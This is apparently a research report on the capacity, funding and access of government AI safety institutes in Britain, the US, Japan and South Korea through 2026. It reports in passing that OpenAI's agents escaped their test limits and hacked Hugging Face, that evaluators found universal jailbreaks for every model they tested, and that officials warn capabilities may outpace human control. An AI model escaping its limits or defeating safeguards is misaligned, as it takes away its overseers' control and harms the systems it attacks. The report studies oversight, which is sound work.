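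Success rates become less informative once models solve most of the easy tasks, so the evaluators also estimate the length of task that a model can finish alone, measured by how long it would take a person. In December 2025 they found this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported. Over a year, the length almost triples if it doubles every eight months and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

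A biology study in the same report examined whether people without specialist training could write workable laboratory instructions for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from scratch. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, people with an AI model were almost five times as likely to succeed as people with only the internet, and the institute tested the capability in a real laboratory. Transformer's account doesn't include the internet group's success rate, and the ratio would be much more alarming if that group had often succeeded than if almost none had. A study like this requires biologists, volunteers and laboratory space, so a small office with a few subscriptions to commercial models could not attempt it.

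The evaluators also measured how long it took them to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. The time rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations, but they found one for every system they tested. They attributed the differences between systems mostly to how much effort each company had put into its defences.

The effect of these tests is less clear. Narayan claims that the institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide release. As the minister responsible, he has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for the jailbreak work, where a tester can show a company a specific flaw. ПульсХаб noted in early 2025 that the institute rarely published its results or made clear whether companies had acted on them. The trends report has since made more results public,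 but it covers models in general. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan replied in Parallel Parliament that the government gives no running commentary on testing. There may be good security reasons for this, but the public can't tell whether the tests have made models safer.

### How the institute lost access in September 2026

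In June 2026 the American government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which stopped foreigners from using them. The same month, a member of the House of Lords who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, warned that access to American models "might be restricted, and it will happen again", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer wanted Britain to build its own model, a proposal the Turing Institute had been promoting for months and might benefit from.

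Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, confirmed that the institute had been left out in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had explained that only a set of American organisations had the model. This explanation was incomplete because, as Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and had still let the institute test it.

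A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed senior American official defended the request, saying that the companies were American and the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

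None of these accounts gives a date for the request, so it isn't certain that it caused Anthropic's decision three weeks earlier. Butcher writes that it did, and Anthropic's announcement of the model gives this some support. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, as quoted in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of Politico's report. But OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before releasing it in early September. Either the request came after that test, or the US had already finished its review, or OpenAI ignored the request, which seems the least likely of the three.

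The British government publicly played the matter down. Officials insisted that the two countries were working closely together, and de Zoete stressed that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models. It was unclear how much of that access the institute would keep when the next models were released. The timing was also awkward because Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, was at the United Nations that week arguing that Britain should be an "honest broker" on AI and that its institute should play a leading role.

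### How access returned in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* said American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Narayan announced the change in a speech in London the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives to talk, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

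Narayan said that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weaker evidence that the institute had regained full access than it seems, because the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, although the Telegraph's report covered unreleased models from all three companies. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything besides Mythos 5.1. The institute most probably did regain its access, but no public statement shows that it received Mythos 5.1.

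Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to The Indian Express's report on the speech, and those agreements did not prevent the interruption.

The episode lasted about six weeks at most and is publicly known to have affected only one model, so the institute remained by far the most capable of its kind outside the United States. It had the same evaluators and computers in September as in August, but without access it could not use them to test Mythos 5.1. The cause lay outside the institute's relationship with the companies, so being a better or more trusted tester would not have prevented the loss. Diplomacy restored the access, and Britain has more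 diplomatic influence in Washington than most members of the institutes' network. A smaller country with an equally capable institute could lose access in the same way and wait much longer to get it back.

### The letter to the prime minister

On the evening of Thursday 26 November, a cyber-attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The department took its online services for the state pension, universal credit and disability benefits offline as a precaution, some for more than 48 hours, and assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Pension and benefit payments continued. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes this as an assessment, not a completed forensic finding, because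 the government had identified neither the attackers nor the tools.

The institute's directors wrote to Burnham that weekend, in a letter dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute published it the next day, when Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. The two directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more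 capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The letter is some of the best evidence that the institute's work informs government decisions. Within a day of its date, Prime Minister Burnham used it to explain a policy to Parliament and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. However, he had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, so the letter supported an existing plan. The attack on the pensions department made the warning more vivid, but an attack by people with AI tools is not evidence for the letter's central claim, which concerns systems that escape human oversight.

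### An offer of expertise to other countries

Burnham also announced that he would open the institute's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that he offered the institute's help in independently evaluating companies' models, and that it would publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. The standards are meant to feed into a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree in November 2027.

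There was already demand for such help. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its tests showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, and the British and Canadian governments later renewed a partnership under which they will explore staff exchanges.

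An institute with little technical capacity could gain more from the offer than from another seat at a meeting, because its staff could learn how to design a cyber task or judge a laboratory protocol from people who have done both. But the offer covers expertise, and Britain cannot consent on developers' behalf to other institutes testing their models. If the British institute needed weeks of lobbying to keep its own access to American models, it is unlikely to be able to share that access with others. The announcement also included no number of places, budget or list of countries, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the offer will build capacity anywhere.

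### Whether the institute should have legal powers

The common criticism of the institute is that it can only ask companies to cooperate. In May 2026 an MP told the government that voluntary commitments were insufficient when leading scientists compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons, according to Westminster Brief. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the governing Labour party has already answered that question, because its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. He thinks the promise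 rested on dangers that were hypothetical in 2024 but that Claude Mythos, which found thousands of unknown security flaws, has made real.

The government replies that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, by the regulators for each sector, and that the institute's role is to build the evidence. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness told a committee that the plan was to build capability in the public sector first, then move quickly to regulate where things go wrong. This was a good argument in 2023, when hardly anyone in government could have judged a company's safety claims. It is weaker now that the institute has over 100 technical staff and its own directors doubt that current safety techniques are adequate. The government has taken some new powers, such as over chatbots that earlier law did not cover, but these do not give the institute a right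 to test anything.

Parliament's oversight of the institute is also weak. The Commons business committee asked to meet the institute's staff in July 2026, waited almost two months for confirmation, and was then given a date when MPs would be away, its chair complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026).

Legal powers would probably help the institute more after a test than in getting access to a model. The institute cannot currently require a company to fix a serious flaw before selling a model in Britain, but a law could. A law could also make testing a condition of sale. That would not have helped the institute get Mythos 5.1, the one model it is known to have missed, because the model was available only to organisations in the United States and Anthropic had no British sales to lose.

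## United States: access to developers on a small budget

The American institute has permission to test the leading companies' models before release, which most institutes lack, but it has far less money than the British one. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its budget has stayed at about $10 million a year. In 2026 it lost two directors within three months, and the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments of models.

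### From announcement to testing in about a year

For its first few months, the institute existed mostly in name. The online reference page *US AI Safety Institute* dates the appointment of its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, to February 2024 and its first $10 million to March. Later that year the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by December it and its British counterpart had published pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

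The institute therefore had little capacity when the government announced it, but about a year later it had evaluators and access to developers. That gap is too short to count as decoupling.

The institute gained access to developers early, probably mainly because the companies are American. They had also promised the Biden administration to share details of their models with the new institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Both the promises and the agreements were voluntary, so the institute has never had a legal right to test a model.

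### What $10 million a year pays for

The institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the 2026 total at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years.

Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money as the American one and more than three times as many staff. ABC News put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The budget ratios differ because they start from different American totals, but both imply that the British institute has roughly $80 to $90 million a year. If the staff ratio also holds for technical staff, the American institute has about thirty technical staff.

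The institute's technical staff seem to be good. Transformer says the institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Araujo and colleagues named Paul Christiano in 2024 as evidence of its expertise, and he was still its head of AI safety in July 2026.

A staff of thirty, however skilled, can't test everything. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none. This is the best public evidence that the difference in funding matters. It isn't conclusive, because the American evaluators may have reported flaws privately or concentrated on capabilities instead of safeguards.

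### The 2025 renaming and the turn towards Chinese models

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The institute would still evaluate American systems, but would also review foreign ones and represent the United States in international discussions.

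The largest change in its published work was whose models it tested. The two joint reports of 2024 covered unreleased American models, but after the renaming, its main published evaluations covered Chinese models that anyone could download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score" to compare how closely models matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

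The institute's stated priorities also changed. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas, including the adoption of American AI, competition with China and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Support for "secure deployment" was the closest to the institute's original purpose.

The institute kept testing American models, and by May 2026 it had, on paper, more access to developers than under Biden. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements covered testing before and after release and built on earlier partnerships, which the institute had renegotiated to suit the new Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The earlier partners were presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, which would bring the number of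 developers to five.

### How the institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, shows what the institute's staff can do without a developer's help. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the evaluators could run it themselves on rented cloud processors. They first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check their setup.

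The evaluators then tested DeepSeek on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The cyber benchmark drew on 285 difficult hacking puzzles. The institute built a software benchmark, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. The institute has kept PortBench private, so developers can't have trained a model on its answers. The evaluators chose the benchmarks before seeing any results, so they could not select the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

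| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

DeepSeek's model came close to the American ones on the public tests in the last two rows but fell well behind on the tests in the first three, which DeepSeek's own report did not include. DeepSeek's figures made the model look about as good as American models released two months earlier, but the institute found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

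To get a single figure for each model, the evaluators borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The evaluators gave the five fields equal weight and converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

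The eight-month figure depends on which fields were included and on weighting them equally. An average over mathematics and science alone would have shown a much smaller gap. The results also don't show why DeepSeek's model did worse on the tests missing from its report. DeepSeek may have reported only favorable results, or the model may have seen some of the public test questions in training.

NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says the institute has revealed little about how it evaluates models. That seems too harsh for this evaluation, for which the institute gives the settings, budgets and statistical model. But the institute also promised fuller accounts of PortBench and of its method.

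The evaluation shows that the institute has enough compute to run a large model repeatedly and evaluators who can build a benchmark. It isn't evidence of developer access, because the model was public. It also didn't test the model's safeguards, so it measured China's position in the AI race more than the model's danger.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the institute. The White House had him removed four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

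Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over about a week later and resigned in July. The administration gave no reason. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. That may be true, but the department would have had reason to say so either way. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while he looked for a successor, and ABC News reported in November that he was still in the role.

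ABC News also mentions staff departures but gives no numbers. Testing seems to have continued despite the leadership turnover. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden.

### The halt in published assessments

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said the institute was still evaluating models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work the institute was already doing.

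The White House had also made the institute take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. This leaves outsiders unsure whether the agreements are still in force, since removing the announcement doesn't itself cancel them.

Despite the halt, NIST published a summary on 17 July of the institute's tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that it was probably the most capable model with public weights when it was released in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of an American model from the previous December, about six months earlier. The order may have mainly concerned American models, or someone may have approved this report individually.

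In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then the original justification was becoming less convincing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the halt was meant to last only until the new arrangements were ready, the institute should have been able to resume soon afterwards. But ABC News reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and later that month the newest model assessment on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the one for GLM-5.2.

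The institute still publishes guidance. By mid-November NIST had announced its recommended practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Such guidance can be valuable, but the public can't learn from it how any particular model behaved.

### A new name and a new place in the hierarchy

The page's title uses the institute's third name. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office also changed its name. The institute's new name is therefore not evidence of a new purpose.

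A change in who supervises the institute matters more. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the institute six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

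Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions related to cyber-attacks and biological weapons, in particular by altering or suppressing the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the institute to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

The critics are right that the institute's independence is at risk, but much of the damage came earlier. The institute's staff still formally answered to the Commerce Department when the White House removed Burns and stopped the reports. The administration also used its influence over testing in September, when it asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. The events give less support to the fear about pleasing industry. OpenAI spoke up for the institute while security officials were restricting it, and the companies had reason to prefer civilian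 testers because national security officials might delay their releases.

The hope for prominence is reasonable because the institute had little influence where it was. In June its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government blocked them, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. NDTV reported that in July the White House left the institute out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. This is close to means-ends decoupling. Officials closer to the decision-makers might find it easier to get their results used.

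Much depends on which of the institute's two supervisors prevails. Kratsios told Congress in July that it needed more resources, while Cairncross was among those who had stopped its reports. The institute could easily gain influence inside the government but lose freedom to inform the public. The clearest sign that it had kept some independence would be a published result that embarrassed an American company.

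### Calls for more money

In June, OpenAI called for the institute to receive more resources and responsibilities. The company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the institute was capable of sophisticated testing, according to Hindustan Times.

The main bill in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the institute in law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. Transformer attributes its failure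 to a House rule that kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling.

Even $20 million would be only a modest gain on the $15 million the institute had in 2026, part of which was a temporary loan. Congress would also have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending. By November none of these proposals had changed the institute's budget, which ABC News still reported as $10 million.

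The US case fits poorly with the idea that crises lead governments to equip their institutes. The country had two crises within a few weeks, over Anthropic's models in June and over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Obernolte cited the attack the same week as proof that the institute was urgently needed, so it did lead to public pressure. But in the following months, the White House tightened its control and the institute got no new money. Trump responded to the incidents by signing a voluntary accord with six companies in September, under which they are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord could leave private firms doing some of the checking that a larger institute might have done.

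The institute may still get more money. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party group of House members who plan to write AI bills. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped draft a separate proposal to give the institute $100 million, will be in the majority from January. But bills that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and Trahan is reworking a different bill, on safety incidents and audits.

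### A reversal, or an institute that was never fully equipped

The second description fits better. A reversed recoupling would need a lasting gap that closed and then reopened, but the American institute's early gap lasted only about a year, as one would expect of a new office. Nor is there good evidence that it has since lost any of the three parts of technical capacity. In July 2026 its evaluators were still testing models. That spring it had enough compute to run one of the largest Chinese models, and it had agreements with more developers than before. But its budget stayed the same for three years while its mandate expanded. Its official page now lists cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models, hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' systems, industry standards and international representation. That is a lot of work for a few dozen people, and it resembles the premature load-bearing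 that Pritchett and his colleagues warned about.

The events of 2026 could still reasonably be called a reversal. Informing the public was part of the institute's work, and it had done so since 2024, but it mostly stopped because officials told it to. In that one function, the institute again does less than its formal role calls for. But it still has its evaluators, so a new director or president could restore publication within weeks, whereas hiring a team from scratch would take a year or more.

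This judgement is less certain for late 2026 than for the summer. The halt removed the best public evidence of what the evaluators were doing, and the government hasn't shown which agreements are still in force. If Christiano and his colleagues left, or developers stopped sending models, the institute could lose much of its technical capacity without anyone outside the government noticing for some time.

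## Japan and South Korea: small new offices inside existing agencies

Japan and South Korea each opened a small AI safety institute inside an existing agency in 2024. Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which works on information security and digital skills. South Korea's is in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body. Two years later, the Japanese government admitted that its institute could not evaluate models itself, though it had already budgeted money to change that. The Korean institute has a technical host and is backed by a law, but its staff and budget are much harder to trace.

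### Japan's institute opened in under eight weeks

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the Japanese institute on 21 December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, works part-time and is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO Holdings. A dozen ministries and agencies take part in the institute, along with five public technical bodies, including IPA itself.

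The institute had three tasks: researching safety standards, studying how to do evaluations, and working with institutes abroad. It had limited capacity for its first two years, but its lack of testing was not decoupling, because testing models was not one of its tasks.

The earliest budget figure for the institute itself is ¥380 million, from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. It appears in 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), which Japan's Cabinet Office presented on 7 April. At the paper's exchange rate, this is about $2.5 million, a quarter of the American institute's annual budget. The ¥600 million in 内閣府's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）* covers the government's whole AI safety category for fiscal 2025, not just the institute.

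Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's deputy director, said in a February 2026 interview with マイナビニュース, *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, that it had about 20 full-time staff and 10 shared with other organizations, such as IPA and the research institute RIKEN. Some of these staff write guidance, coordinate ministries or work on standards, so the number of evaluators was well below 30.

### An evaluation guide and the contractors behind its software

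The first product of Japan's institute was a comparison of the country's AI guidelines for business with the American risk management framework from NIST. Its best-known product is a guide for companies on evaluating AI systems, including checking whether a system gives harmful answers or leaks personal data. The institute revised the guide in March 2025 to cover systems that handle images as well as text. It also published a guide to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and expanded it after a trial on a prototype that looked up documents to answer questions.

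Companies had trouble applying the evaluation guide because they had to turn its general advice into test questions and data. In September 2025 the institute therefore released free software with ready-made test data, which companies can adapt to their own systems. AISI Japan's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), describes about ten companies meeting from October to discuss improvements.

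The people who wrote the guide had to know the research and be able to talk to companies, but they did not have to run a model. Building the software required evaluators, at least some of whom worked outside the safety institute. According to the Cabinet Office, the electronics company NEC and other contractors developed a tool that automatically checks AI output for harmful content, and the safety institute published it under its own name. That tool is almost certainly the same software. The National Institute of Informatics, one of the five partner bodies, also made safety datasets for Japanese language models, which the safety institute supplied to other countries under its own name.

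A small office can legitimately do a lot of good by paying specialists and publishing the results. But someone who counted the institute's publications would have overestimated how much of the work it could do itself.

The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. As a result, it found, the institute had produced only guidance for companies and had not examined models for hidden backdoors or attempts to manipulate opinion. The economy ministry (経済産業省), which oversees IPA, had already called the institute's staff and budget weak in January, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

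Meyer and Rowan would not have expected this candour, since they thought governments rarely inspect what they control. The officials were probably candid partly because they wanted to expand the institute, and describing it as inadequate helped their case. Their verdict may therefore be somewhat harsh, but the detail about who built the software makes it believable.

### The plan for 200 staff

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to strengthen the institute, aiming for a staff of 200, as in Britain. She cited growing public anxiety about AI safety. That day, a committee of her Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to use the British institute as its benchmark and to expand Japan's institute from 30 staff to 60 as a first step. The committee also wanted foreign developers to commission the institute to evaluate their models before release, and stronger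 cyber security testing because attackers had begun to use AI. Four days later the Cabinet adopted a national AI plan that called for doubling the staff immediately.

| Date | Staff | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 30 | Hiramoto's figure, including about 10 shared staff |
| April 2026 | 31 | Cabinet Office figure, including shared staff |
| Fiscal year to March 2027 | 60 | Cabinet Office roadmap |
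| Within about three years | 100 | Cabinet Office roadmap |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's order |

The order for 200 people therefore became a plan for 100. By April 2026, the date of the latest official count, the expansion had hardly begun. The government was recruiting researchers, and in mid-February the Cabinet Office had started asking ministries to lend staff, starting with 13 posts lasting one or two years. Five posts were for work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as healthcare, and three were for security. The other five covered administration, foreign liaison and a survey of how people use AI. These officials could free researchers from paperwork, but few of them would be evaluators.

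Funding grew faster than staff. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion (roughly $59 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, about 23 times the previous year's figure and almost six times what the American institute receives in a year. Supplementary budgets are one-off, however, so this should not be read as an annual budget. The money also pays for research on robot safety by another national institute, and it is far more than 31 people could spend by themselves. Under the economy ministry's plan for one part of the expansion, IPA would pass the money to private contractors, who are to create datasets and testing tools.

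Regular funding looks much smaller. In a budget summary for fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office requested ¥680 million for work by the institute and related bodies, including on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The ruling party's committee was right to ask for stable annual grants, since an institute can't easily offer permanent jobs on one-off money.

The expansion does not seem to have started with a crisis. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed governments, appeared in April 2026, months after Takaichi's order. The party's proposal also referred to carrying out the supplementary budget, so the funding was under way before the order. However, the Cabinet Office's background material includes Anthropic's November 2025 account of a Chinese state-backed group using Claude for hacking, which may have added urgency.

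Comparison with Britain seems to have mattered more. The party and the prime minister both used the British institute as their standard, and the Cabinet Office compared Japan's staff and funding with the British and American figures. Japan had joined the international network in November 2024, and the large budget followed about a year later. This fits the more hopeful account of recognition, in which membership leads ministers to ask why their own institute is behind. But the network's influence is hard to separate from that of Britain's example, which Japanese officials could have followed without joining the network.

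### Japan's cyber test and its agreements with developers

By October 2026 the institute had tested how well AI models could write code that exploits security flaws. 春夏冬 reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored an average of 2.80 out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. The institute judged the abilities of GLM-5.2, which was openly released, to be "limited". GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the institute must have done this work after the Cabinet Office's verdict in April.

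This is the best evidence that the Japanese institute is gaining technical capacity. If the staff explanation is right, this kind of test should also come first, because anyone could download GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 was already on the market. Still, the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. A model can do badly because it lacks the skill, or because the evaluators gave it too few attempts or poor tools. IPA's background in information security probably helped, and it isn't clear how much of the test the institute's own staff designed and ran. If contractors did most of it, the test would be more like the software of 2025 than a sign that the institute has changed.

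Two American developers have signed agreements with the institute, Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. The Cabinet Office published the main points of the Anthropic agreement, which are sharing information about evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on technology trends. These points don't include early access to models. The Cabinet Office's April paper lists evaluating new products from companies with agreements as a future activity, which suggests the institute was not yet doing it.

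Mythos seems to have increased the demand for access. In June the Japanese government drafted a revision of its national AI plan, half a year after adopting it. According to *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*, a report in the South Korean newspaper 아시아투데이, the draft made the institute responsible for evaluating AI models' cyber abilities and for working with developers and foreign governments to get access to the newest models. So the crisis widened the institute's mandate after the money had arrived. It also exposed the institute more to the charge of decoupling, because the government now expects it to test models that it may still lack access to.

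Most of the institute's computing resources are also still only planned. In April the Cabinet Office noted that other countries' institutes had dedicated test facilities and computing resources, and the ¥8.8 billion is meant to pay for similar ones in Japan. The roadmap calls for the institute to build its test environment during fiscal 2026 and then carry out evaluations, including tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons.

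Other Japanese bodies are building their own capacity. In October 2026 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), another partner body, announced a platform that will keep testing AI systems with borderline questions rather than rely on a fixed set. NICT is working with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet, and hopes to start operating the platform in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). Japan could end up with good evaluators and computers but have few of them in its AI safety institute.

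### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and opened its institute that November, the same month the international network first met. Korea AISI's *AISI Career* page presents the institute's mission as following from the declaration that leaders signed at the summit. The timing fits symbolic adoption, since a host without an institute would have looked odd, but it fits a sincere commitment equally well.

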